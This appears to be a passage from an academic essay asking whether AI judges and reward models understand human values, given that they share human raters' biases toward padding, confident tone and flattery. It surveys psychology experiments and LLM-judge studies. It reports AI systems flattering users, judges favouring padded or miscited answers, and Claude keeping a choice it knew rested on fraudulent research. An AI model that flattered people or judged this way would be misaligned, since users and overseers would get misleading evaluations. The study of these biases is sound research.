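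Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a test of whether an AI judge can replace a human annotator. They repeatedly draw a small panel of human labels for each item, replace one with the AI judge's label, and measure how much agreement falls. By default, the judge passes if the test shows that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. In a trial with 18 models and 20 datasets, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings. This rose to 95 when each judge used the best of five prompting methods for it.

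The procedure is useful because many rating tasks have no independent answer key. But it measures whether an AI judge preserves the annotators' shared judgments, which can be mistaken. If most annotators preferred the three-week egg answer, a judge would maintain the panel's agreement by sharing that preference and reduce it by choosing the correct answer.

The most useful cases are those where raters' habits conflict with what they care about. Suppose a rater chooses a flattering answer, learns that it was wrong, and changes their mind. A judge could predict the first choice just by learning the rater's habits. If it also predicts the change of mind and can explain why it happened, it is much harder to argue that the judge is only copying votes.

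### Could tests made for people fail on models?

The argument so far treats an error in a person and the same error in a machine as similar evidence about understanding. A sceptic can object that we know much more about how people understand and misunderstand things than about how models do. A tired nurse's bias towards longer answers counts only slightly against the strong evidence that the nurse understands them, but there may be no such evidence for an AI judge.

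In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make this objection precise. They first argue that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question is enough to expose the mistake.

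They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of all interpretations that a person might have. A keystone set, S, is the smallest set of questions for which the following holds:

If f is in Fₕ, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who answers every question in S correctly must therefore understand the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside Fₕ, so the model could answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere in a way that no person would be. Mancoridis and her co-authors call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages. So a test built for people shows understanding in a model only if the model misunderstands things in the ways people do.

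In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme, but correctly answered that its own words did not rhyme. They argue that no person would give this combination of answers.

To find out how common this is, the team tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they misclassified about 28% of examples (guessing would misclassify 50%) and got about 40% wrong both when writing new examples and when editing existing ones. Requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept made its later answers only modestly more reliable.

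The team also asked models to produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether it fit the concept. On average, the two answers conflicted about 11% of the time. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o but only 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the AI judges of late 2026. The argument about tests, though, depends only on the possibility that models misunderstand in unfamiliar ways.

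The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that tests for people often rely on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems, which may succeed by memorising answers or exploiting shortcuts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, give the example of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard stories about false beliefs, but much worse after small changes to the stories. Psychologists have other reasons to think that children have this ability, such as how early it appears, and they would need similar evidence for a model.

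This is a strong reply to the parity test because it gives a principled reason to treat people and AI judges differently. When a person explains why flattery is not a good reason to prefer an answer, we can reasonably infer that they will recognise empty flattery in most other cases. The same explanation from a model is weaker evidence that it will. Someone could therefore justifiably start out much surer that a nurse understands human values than that an AI judge does, without simply being prejudiced against machines.

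The experiments are less convincing than the argument because the team did not give people the same tasks. Instead, the team looked through the models' mistakes and judged that people who understood the concepts would not have made them. That may be right about the rhyme scheme. It is less obvious for the psychological biases, where models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Many people who can define a bias might also struggle to spot it in a stranger's story. Without a human comparison, it is hard to know how much of the gap between defining and using a concept is specific to models.

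The tests also don't distinguish a missing ability from a one-off mistake. In another experiment, models graded their own answers, and each time a model marked a correct answer as wrong, the team counted it as a misunderstanding. A person who did this once in an exam might only have misread the question.

More importantly, the potemkin argument doesn't support claim (1). It makes a model's successes weaker evidence of understanding, but it gives no new reason to think that the model's biases show a lack of it. A potemkin is, by definition, a pattern of answers that no person would give, and people clearly have a weakness for padding or flattery. The biases that AI judges share with people are therefore the wrong place to look for unfamiliar misunderstandings. A more troubling sign would be a judge that explains very well what a grieving user needs, gives its highest score to an answer that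 mocks the user, and then agrees, when asked, that mockery is cruel.

### What would count against hidden competence

Blaming every failure on performance would also excuse too much, because anything could then be said to understand. Someone could insist that a few lines of code that always pick the longer answer understand human values deeply but have no good way to express that understanding. Millière and Buckner warn that a performance explanation needs independent evidence, or it becomes a way to protect a theory from the facts. They add that researchers rarely supply such evidence even for people, and that many cognitive scientists doubt whether competence and performance are so sharply separate.

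A good definition of capability rules out some of the worst cases. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and not by coincidence. The code that picks the longer answer fails this test. It is right when the better answer happens to be longer, but it would not reliably choose a better answer that was shorter under any conditions.

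The tests also have to be demanding. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues about neural networks that recognise objects as well as people do. Many researchers take this as a sign that the networks recognise objects in a human way, but Bowers and colleagues find the evidence remarkably weak. They recommend severe testing, in which a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Matching people's accuracy is not a severe test of the claim that a network recognises objects as people do, because a network that worked quite differently could match it too.

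In a severe test of an AI judge, researchers would name the suspected obstacle before looking at the results. If they blame missing facts, they should predict that errors will be concentrated in answers that need those facts, and that supplying the facts will help. This help must not give away the verdict. Researchers could tell the judge that eggs keep for a week, but not that the short answer is better, because the judge must still work out which answer serves the user better. The judge should also succeed on unfamiliar cases, so that memory can't explain the improvement.

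Researchers can also look for an ability inside a model. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a model's internal information to a map. Someone who always reads a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, even though the map is accurate. Similarly, a judge could hold accurate information about which answer is better but consistently misuse it, and so make a regular error despite having the knowledge needed to avoid it.

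A judge's internal states may contain information that the judge never uses. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't understand it. To test whether a judge uses the information, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes to match. In a biased reward model, they could look for one state that tracks whether an answer is correct and another that tracks its length. If weakening the length signal made the model's verdicts follow correctness more closely, the bias had probably been masking an ability to recognise correct answers.

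A positive result would show that the judge can use information about correctness, which is only part of what it needs to understand what people value. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether internal information of this kind amounts to understanding. The test is valuable mainly because a judge can fail it. If researchers remove each obstacle that the judge's defenders have named and the errors remain, the defenders should accept the same sort of conclusion about the judge that Nim's failure to learn grammar supported about chimpanzees.

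## Can one consistently deny that swayed raters understand values?

One can keep claim (1), that exploitable errors rule out an understanding of human values, by rejecting claim (3) and denying that human raters have this understanding. In the flat version of this denial, people who fall for padding and flattery don't understand values. In the graded version, they understand values partly, and less well in unfamiliar cases. In the narrow version, they understand values, but a hurried rating doesn't express that understanding.

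### Can experiments show that people are incompetent?

Since the 1970s, psychologists and philosophers have argued over a similar flat claim, that ordinary people are not competent reasoners. *Ending the Rationality Wars* quotes one writer's view that the human mind is "not built to work by the rules of probability". The reasoning errors behind this view are much larger than most of the errors in raters' votes.

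Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a puzzle that Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird gave to 128 university students. Each of four cards had one half hidden. The students had to say which hidden halves they needed to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. They needed to see the hidden halves of two cards, the one showing a circle on the left and the one showing no circle on the right. Only five students got it right. In follow-up work, people who had asked for only the first of these cards were shown both uncovered, and the second had a circle on the left. Many agreed that the second card broke the rule but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it.

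Training doesn't always help. Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, recount an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of the people with no background in statistics, 89% thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among graduate students who had studied statistics, 85% made the same mistake.

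If errors like these show that people lack the competence to reason, a steady preference for flattery could show that they lack competence with values. Cohen (2008), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, an essay first published in 1981, resists the conclusion about reasoning. Cohen points out that the students who fail these tests go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. The main argument, as Stich reconstructs it, has three steps:

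1. Standards of good reasoning rest on people's intuitions about particular cases. Philosophers arrive at the standards by looking for the simplest principles that fit most of those intuitions.
2. A psychologist who describes people's underlying competence works from the same intuitions in the same way.
3. The description must therefore match the standards. People still make mistakes, but these come from inattention, poor memory and other failures of performance.

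Behavioral and Brain Sciences published Cohen's essay in 1981 with nearly thirty commentaries, including replies from Kahneman, Tversky and Stich. In a later paper, Stich argues that people may differ in their reasoning competence, as French and Korean speakers differ in their linguistic competence. Cohen would then have to say whose competence sets the standard. If each person's own competence sets it, bad reasoning is correct for anyone whose competence is poor. If the majority's competence sets it, most people's reasoning habits are correct by definition, even where they plainly reason badly about probability. Stich thinks people in fact defer to experts on reasoning.

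Cohen's argument is more plausible for human values than for probability, because human values depend on people in a way that the laws of probability don't. If nobody's considered judgements reflected human values, it would be hard to say what made those values human. But Stich's objection still applies, because one person can misunderstand what others value, and a majority can vote for a flattering answer that they would reject on reflection. So the argument supports people's considered judgements in general, not any particular rater or vote.

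The experiments also provide too little evidence for the flat denial. When Wason and Johnson-Laird's puzzle was about whether sealed envelopes had the right stamp, 22 of 24 people solved it, although the logic was the same as in the abstract version. People who fail with abstract cards can reason well about familiar things, so their errors show the limits of an ability they do have.

Daniel Dennett's view offers another way to deny outright that swayed raters understand values. Dennett holds that crediting people with beliefs presupposes that they are rational, so someone who is seriously irrational has no coherent beliefs for us to credit them with. Stich replies that we presuppose only that they are like us, so only bizarre errors, which we can't imagine making ourselves, are an obstacle. Anyone can imagine choosing a polished answer over a plain one when tired, so on this view the choice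 doesn't stop us from saying that the rater understands values. It would be odd to treat the same choice as decisive evidence that an AI judge doesn't.

### The price of the flat denial

Someone can still flatly deny that swayed raters understand values by setting a very high standard for understanding. Plato and Aristotle set a similar precedent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by treating *episteme*, a Greek term close to "understanding", as an exceptionally high achievement. But everyone probably falls for padding, confidence or flattery sometimes, so nobody would meet the standard. A hospice nurse would not count as understanding what grieving people need, and neither would someone who has never thought about it. People would then need a new word for what the nurse has and the other person lacks.

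Flatly denying that swayed human raters understand values would also undermine the complaint that AI judges don't. In *MoReBench*, which introduced a test of moral reasoning for language models, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) wrote that these systems "do not fundamentally understand the values projected onto them". Most readers will take this as a contrast with people, and the denial would remove that contrast.

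Flatly denying that swayed raters understand values also undermines the evidence for that denial. Someone can identify a preference for flattery as an error only by recognising that flattery doesn't serve the user. The researchers who make that judgement, and the readers who accept it, have the same weaknesses as the raters. If those weaknesses meant they didn't understand values, they would have no good grounds for calling the preference a mistake.

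### Partial understanding

The graded version avoids these problems because it allows that people understand a good deal. It also fits well with the abilities account of moral understanding that Alison Hills defended in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). A later restatement by Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, lists six. Let p be a moral claim, such as that it is wrong to mock a grieving user, and let q be the reason it is true, that mockery adds to their pain. Someone who understands why p is true accepts both and can, in the right circumstances:

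- follow another person's explanation of why p is true
- explain it in their own words
- conclude p when told q
- draw a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′
- give the reason q when told p
- give the reason q′ when told p′

Hills requires these abilities only "to at least some extent". People can be better at some of them than at others, and how well they do can vary from case to case. Paulina Sliwa's rival account, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, also seems to allow for degrees, because it treats moral understanding as an ability, and abilities vary.

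*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses an example from the philosopher Karen Jones that closely fits the graded denial. Peter is committed to avoiding sexism and can spot flagrant cases. If someone explains why a subtler remark is sexist, he can sometimes see it, but he is bad at recognising the next one for himself. In terms of the list, he can partly follow explanations but struggles to reach new conclusions. Yu and Rau's participants may be like Peter, since they lost trust in an AI system only when its praise became excessive.

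Hills holds that nobody can understand why something is true if it is false, so a rater who picks the worse answer can't understand why it is better. Dishaw argues that someone who makes such a mistake may still understand much of the situation. In one of his examples, a journalist called Anna is about to leave for a dangerous region and decides to lie to her parents to spare them worry. Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong decision, but Anna rightly counts the lie against her plan and sparing her parents worry in its favour. She goes wrong only in weighing the two. A rater can make the same kind of mistake in choosing a kind answer over a candid one.

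### Degrees for AI judges too

Anyone who grants Peter and Anna partial understanding can't demand complete understanding from an AI judge. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a standard that applies to both people and AI systems. It defines a domain by a set of questions, and understanding the domain as being able to answer them satisfactorily. By this standard, a rater or a model might understand what bereaved people need from an answer but not what chemists need.

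Language models do well on some of Hills's abilities. MoReBench consists of moral dilemmas, each with a checklist of points that philosophers thought a good analysis should cover. The philosophers had written checklists, while the models had written essays, so *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) gave models the philosophers' task and measured how much of the human checklists theirs captured. GPT-5.4's checklists captured 88.0%, while its essays had scored 68.2%. Part of the models' apparent weakness also came from the marking. Of the philosophers' criteria, 44% broke the benchmark's own rule about how general they should be, and rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

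These results may make the models look better than they are. Mistral 7B, a small and old model, captured 85.7% of the human checklists, more than the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.6%). Either small models know nearly as many moral considerations as large ones, or the measure rewards long lists that mention everything. An AI judge also decided what counted as captured. Zhu and Lazar say that a checklist shows what a model knows, and that organising this knowledge into a reasonable answer is a different task.

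Models do worse when they have to reach conclusions. Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some gave morally mature justifications for much less mature choices. If this is understanding at all, it is uneven, and Peter's is uneven in a different way.

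Some researchers doubt that degrees of competence make sense for models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we often explain people's behavior by an underlying competence, but that it is contested whether language models have moral competence at all. One reason for doubt is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints instead of a stable one of its own. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises a similar worry about stable commitments and proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of by comparison with people.

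It is reasonable to require stability, but in a parity test the requirement must apply to the raters as well. In the experiments on interpersonal conflict, people became more convinced that they were in the right after an AI system took their side. If such shifts lower the estimate of a model's understanding, they should lower the estimate of a person's too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

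### Errors about facts and errors about values

The narrow version starts from raters' working conditions. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512; the right answer is 40,320. Samuels and colleagues don't find this worrying, because nobody could do the calculation in five seconds. They are more troubled by an experiment in which spinning a wheel influenced people's estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Raters with three minutes to check a long story are more like the people given five seconds than the people who saw the wheel.

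Haste doesn't explain every error, so it also matters what each error is about. Hills gives an example with a moral premise, that tax rises that hit poorer people harder are unjust, and a factual premise, that a rise in sales tax hits poorer people harder. Together they imply that a rise in sales tax is unjust. Hills sees nothing wrong with taking the factual premise from an expert. Someone whom the expert misleads will reach the wrong conclusion about the tax while still understanding what makes a tax unjust.

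Missing a false claim is nearly always an error of this kind, whether the claim is about eggs, a story or a computer program. The error can also involve values when the judge should have realised that it needed to check. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, count recognising gaps in one's information as one of five parts of moral competence. Someone who approves a drug dose without wondering whether it is correct may have failed to grasp how much is at stake.

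Trusting a confident tone is usually a factual error too, because the rater uses the tone to guess whether the answer is true. It becomes an error about values if the rater knows the certainty is unfounded and still prefers the confident answer to an honest "I'm not sure". Arena voters' dislike of answers that admit a model's limits might be an example, though many may just have wanted an answer.

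A preference for length is harder to classify because it can come from two different mistakes. A rater who skims a long answer and assumes it contains more information is wrong about its content. A rater who notices the padding and still thinks the answer serves the user better has misjudged what the user needs. Crowdworkers who had to explain their choices mostly rejected padding, which suggests that skimming accounts for much of the preference in ordinary votes. Skimming can't explain the same preference in an AI judge, which processes the whole text, but the judge may still fail to recognise padding.

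Flattery is the closest of the four to an error about values, but some flattery involves only a factual error, such as wrongly agreeing that eggs keep for three weeks. Telling someone who has wronged a friend that they did nothing wrong is a mistake about how people should treat each other, and a rater who prefers this answer to a needed correction seems to share the mistake.

The rater might instead know that the correction is better and choose the praise because it is pleasant. Dishaw's example of a hedge fund manager helps to separate these cases. The manager can explain why it would be wrong to buy the rights to a vital medicine and raise its price, but doesn't see that as a reason not to do it. Dishaw counts this as a failure of understanding. A manager who concluded that he shouldn't raise the price, and then gave in to greed, would fail only in motivation. Many participants in the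 conflict experiments called the flattering systems "fair" or "objective", so they seem to have misjudged the case rather than knowingly indulged themselves.

Even a serious misjudgement may leave some understanding in place. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts, despite the victim's screams. Hills suggests that many of them accepted the experimenter's apparent view that this was all right while also grasping for themselves that it was wrong. Without evidence, this kind of claim could excuse anything, but Hills can point to the participants' hesitation and protests. A click on the more flattering answer provides no such evidence, so a defender of the raters would have to look elsewhere, for example at their reasons.

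Sorting the errors this way removes much of the case against the raters, and just as much of the case against AI judges, because the high rates of missed errors are weak evidence about whether a judge understands values. The evidence that still counts mainly concerns undeserved agreement and padding that the judge could see was empty.

### What a consistent denial requires

The narrow version doesn't actually deny claim (3), because it holds that raters understand values but choose badly in a hurry, which means that they understand and also have exploitable errors. Anyone who accepts this version must give up claim (1) and can't quickly infer from an AI judge's bias that it lacks understanding. They must also treat a reward model's score as cautiously as a human rater's click, because the score too may reflect only part of what the judge can do.

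The graded version is therefore the only denial that is both consistent and useful. It replaces claim (1) with a weaker one, that exploitable errors about values are a sign of incomplete understanding. On this view, raters and AI judges both understand human values incompletely. Someone who holds it may add that AI judges understand much less, but must show this for each ability separately, using errors about values, and must accept the result if people do worse on some abilities. On flattery, for example, neither people nor AI judges do consistently better.

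Both the graded and the narrow versions also imply that a correction should affect the two kinds of error differently. Telling a rater how long eggs keep should reverse a verdict that rested on a false belief about eggs, but it would not change the verdict of a rater who thinks praise matters more than safety. *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification* (Dawes, 2000) gives some reason to expect corrections to work. Dawes reports that people are poor at producing logical conclusions but impressively good at recognising rational ones. The people who kept defending their choice of card after seeing the hidden circle, however, give reason to doubt that corrections will work.

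## Do the errors shrink when the judge has more time, knowledge or a warning?

Researchers can test whether an error is a lapse by having the judge evaluate the same answers again with one change, such as more time, more knowledge, higher stakes or a warning in the instructions. If the judge already had the ability to avoid the error, its verdicts should improve. People and AI judges can both take this correction test, although some AI judges can take only part of it.

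### What counts as an improvement

A warning about length can make a judge choose fewer long answers without making it a better judge. Suppose two hypothetical judges with the same preference for length compare 100 pairs in which the longer answer is padded and worse, and 100 in which it is more complete and better. Someone then warns both judges about their preference for length.

| | Right when the longer answer is worse | Right when the longer answer is better | Right overall |
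|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges, before the warning | 20 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 57.5% |
| Judge A, after the warning | 80 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 86.5% |
| Judge B, after the warning | 90 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 52.5% |

Judge A can now tell padding from content, which suggests it already had the ability and only needed a reminder. Judge B now simply prefers the shorter answer. A few lines of code that pick the longer answer would do the same if one word were changed. A researcher who tested them only on pairs in which the longer answer was worse would rank B above A.

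Results like A's, unlike B's, are evidence that the judge understands. Unchanged verdicts aren't evidence of understanding either, but they count against the judge only if the added time, knowledge or warning addressed the real cause of the error. For example, a warning about length won't help a rater whose error comes from not knowing how long eggs keep.

### People with something at stake

The better evidence on people concerns stakes and knowledge, because neither Wen's team nor Si's randomly assigned people different amounts of time. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had students read arguments for a new comprehensive exam at their university. According to *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014), some students read three strong arguments, such as the claim that the exam would earn the university the highest rating from a national accrediting board. Others read nine specious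 ones, including the claim that examining graduate students but not undergraduates is like racial discrimination.

The researchers also varied when the exam would start. Students who thought it would start the next year found the three strong arguments more persuasive than the nine specious ones, while those who thought it was ten years away found the nine more persuasive. This result would be expected if the error were a lapse, because the students whom the exam would not affect could probably have seen through the comparison with racial discrimination but had little reason to try. A paid rater judging an answer to a stranger's question has similarly little at stake.

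The 1984 result fits a theory that Petty and Cacioppo had been developing since the late 1970s. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, they hold that surface cues matter more as people become less motivated or less able to examine the arguments. Someone who cares about the topic but can't follow the arguments may still have to rely on a cue such as the speaker's credibility. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, had already found that a speaker's expertise mattered more to students, and the quality of the arguments less, when the topic hardly affected them.

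Other experiments complicate this finding. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people either six arguments or two. Those who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six, while those who didn't were influenced by how likeable the speaker was. That fits the earlier finding if the six arguments were sound, because a careful reader should find six good reasons more convincing than two. A later study, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three. It raised the stakes for some students by letting them vote on their own exam questions. Neither the stakes nor the number of arguments had a significant overall effect.

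*A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) also discusses a problem of circularity. If researchers call an argument strong because it persuades people who think about it carefully, then the finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers follows from the definition. But the circularity doesn't explain why students with little at stake preferred the longer list of bad arguments.

Experiments by Weaver and her co-authors suggest that attentive readers may even penalise padding. In one, 34 smokers saw either a health agency's ten reasons to quit or only the two most serious. Those who saw two were more inclined to quit (5.36 against 3.90 on a seven-point scale). In a similar experiment on exercise with 54 students, three reasons worked better than ten for those who enjoy thinking hard (4.99 against 3.66). The other students showed no clear difference.

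### People who know the subject

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, tested whether knowledge protects people from being swayed by length. They had 120 students spend two minutes listing what they knew about preserving the environment and two minutes listing what they had done about it. A week or two later, the students read an interview with someone who gave three arguments against preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and either long (about 160 words on average) or short (71 to 83 words). The long versions contained essentially the same information as the short ones.

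The students then gave their own opinion on a 15-point scale, where a higher number meant more agreement with the speaker. Those who had listed least averaged about 5.4 after the long arguments and 3.9 after the short ones. Length made almost no difference to those who had listed most (3.5 and 3.4), but they averaged about 4.0 after strong arguments and 2.8 after weak ones.

This fits the idea that length bias comes partly from ignorance, but the difference between the groups in how much length mattered was not statistically significant. Students who could list a lot about the environment may also have cared more about it, so their knowledge may not be what protected them.

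Wood and colleagues don't dwell on their most telling result. The students who knew least were biased towards length, and strong arguments changed their opinions no more than weak ones. Yet when asked how valid the arguments were, they rated the strong ones at about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones at about 6.4, much as the better-informed students did. They could recognise a good argument when asked about it, but they didn't use that ability when forming an opinion.

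Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied the role of knowledge in judging AI answers. They showed people who had finished high school eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, each with an AI model's answer. Participants decided whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for every correct verdict. Half the answers were wrong. The study had five versions, with 25 people in each, that differed in what accompanied the answer.

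Participants also said how familiar they were with each problem. The table compares verdicts by people who said they knew the answer with verdicts by people who said they couldn't solve the problem. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct verdicts, knew the answer | Correct verdicts, couldn't solve it | False trust, knew the answer | False trust, couldn't solve it |
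|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 46.7% | 29.2% | 54.3% |
| An argument that it was right | 76.9% | 51.2% | 33.3% | 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against it | 61.5% | 56.7% | 28.6% | 45.9% |

When people read only an argument in favour of the AI's answer, those who said they knew the answer were right about three-quarters of the time, while those who couldn't solve the problem did hardly better than guessing. Knowledge may not explain the whole difference. People who said they knew the answer had to write it down before they saw the AI's, and committing to it first may also have helped. The problems they knew were few and probably easier.

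A language model wrote the arguments for and against, so this version of the study also tests whether an AI-written critique helps people. Across all levels of familiarity, participants who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 58.0% for those who saw only the favourable argument and 54.2% for those who saw no explanation. They also accepted more of the right answers than those who saw no explanation (67.7% against 60.4%). Judge A showed the same kind of selective improvement, but a far larger one. Each group gave only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so the differences could be due to chance. People who read the model's raw reasoning were right as often overall as those who saw both sides (60.4%), but they accepted more of both the right and the wrong answers.

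### Warning an AI judge

The closest equivalent for AI judges is *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It tested three prompted judges on seven biases, with 500 items for each: towards length, confident wording, neat formatting, invented citations, a cheerful tone, the supposed majority opinion, and whichever answer came first. For confident wording, a language model rewrote a false answer as "an indisputable fact" and made the true answer sound hesitant.

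Each judge worked under three main conditions:

- **Standard instructions** told it to choose the correct answer, avoid bias and give no explanation.
- **A warning** added a description of the bias. For length, it said that a longer answer is not necessarily more correct, and that the judge should neither favour long answers nor penalise short ones.
- **A second look** had the judge reason step by step about whether a named bias had affected its first verdict, and then choose again.

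The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judges chose the correct answer under standard instructions, with a warning and after a second look, in that order.

| Feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0, 95.2, 98.6 | 95.0, 94.4, 95.8 | 76.4, 75.4, 91.6 |
| Confident wording | 99.0, 99.0, 99.4 | 92.4, 96.0, 96.2 | 92.8, 96.4, 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6, 96.8, 98.4 | 95.2, 94.6, 97.2 | 91.2, 90.8, 95.6 |
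| Invented citations | 78.8, 90.6, 84.4 | 71.2, 82.8, 82.4 | 51.0, 74.8, 65.6 |

Warnings probably had no real effect on length or formatting bias. Accuracy fell in five of those six cases, but only by a few items out of 500. Warnings worked much better against invented citations, raising Gemma's accuracy by nearly 24 percentage points.

The judges did better on a second look in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which became slightly less consistent when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The largest gain was Gemma's on length, from 76.4% to 91.6%.

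It is less clear why the second look helped. The standard instructions ruled out a written explanation, so some of the gain may have come from writing out the reasoning. In an extra experiment, the researchers asked Claude to check for "any systematic bias" without naming one. Its accuracy on length rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when they named length. Naming the bias therefore mattered more than reconsidering for length, but the unnamed check worked about as well as the named one for tone and order.

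### Reasoning first and naming the flaw

If reasoning before a verdict gives an AI judge something like extra time, it should reduce bias. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), which included tests with redundant padding, reaches the general conclusion in its title. Soumik tried several remedies on comparisons that included pairs built to mislead judges. Step-by-step reasoning was the best single remedy for three of the five judges, with accuracy of 87.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 76.4% for GPT-4o and 70.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet in Soumik's padding test, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o favour padded answers. More reasoning can therefore improve a judge's verdicts overall while making one of its biases worse.

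Written reasons are also a poor guide to what influenced a verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as the work of an expert, a person, a language model or an unknown source, and then swapped the labels. On one set of comparisons, swapping "human" and "language model" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and a Gemini model's by 22%. The judges justified their choices by the answers' clarity, fluency or completeness, and didn't mention the labels. People in the choice-blindness experiments were no better at reporting the causes of their choices.

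A judge can identify the flaw in an answer and still prefer it. One of Yin's questions was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. Claude chose an answer that cited the paper as documenting a link with vaccination over a hesitant answer that there is no link. On its second look, Claude correctly described the paper as fraudulent research that had confirmed nothing. But it kept its choice, which it considered unbiased because the answer addressed the question more directly.

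This was the most common way the second look failed on citations. Of the 106 citation items Claude first got wrong, it corrected 28 with a second look and 62 with the warning. Claude's excuse has some merit here, since the question does ask about the paper, but Claude had the fact it needed and gave it too little weight. Wood's less-informed students similarly rated the weak arguments poorly but were persuaded by them anyway.

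### Obeying a warning without understanding it

A judge that follows a warning may not understand the reason for it, and Yin's three new question sets, which cover citations, confident wording and formatting, can't rule this out. In each set, every wrong answer had the attractive feature and no right answer did. A judge could therefore have scored 100% on the citation set by rejecting every answer with a citation. That set also can't reveal overcorrection, because none of its correct answers had a citation.

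Judges sometimes overcorrect when the better answer has the feature they were told to ignore. The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked padding down when told to ignore length, so they may have treated "ignore length" as "penalise length".

Human raters, like AI judges, can follow a warning without understanding it. An annotator told not to reward length may start choosing the shorter answer every time, and a supervisor who checks only pairs where the longer answer is padded will see only correct choices. A change in choices after a warning therefore doesn't, on its own, show that a person or an AI judge understood it. Both should also be tested on pairs in which the better answer has the feature they were warned about.

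A harder version of the test would describe the user's situation instead of giving the judge a rule about length. Without mentioning length, researchers could say that the person asking about eggs is standing at the fridge with a hungry child, and then that the same question comes from someone writing a leaflet on food safety. A judge that understands what each user needs should favour the short answer for the parent and may well favour the fuller one for the leaflet. If it can also explain its choices, it is doing more than following an instruction.

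General advice to be careful, as opposed to a specific warning, has had limited success with both human and AI judges. Wood and colleagues told their students that reading someone else's view puts people in the right frame of mind to be "critical and careful", but length still influenced those who knew little. Yin's standard instructions already told the AI judges to avoid bias, and Claude's check, which didn't name the bias, did little to reduce the effect of length. The experiments differ too much to rank people against AI judges, but neither group reliably found the problem without help.

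### Judges that can't take a warning

A reward model usually returns only a number. A researcher can't tell it that padding is worthless and ask it to score the answer again, unless its developers trained it to follow such instructions. Retraining it on examples in which padded answers lose, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did, produces a different judge. Any improvement would show that the model can learn to discount padding, but not whether the earlier version could already do so.

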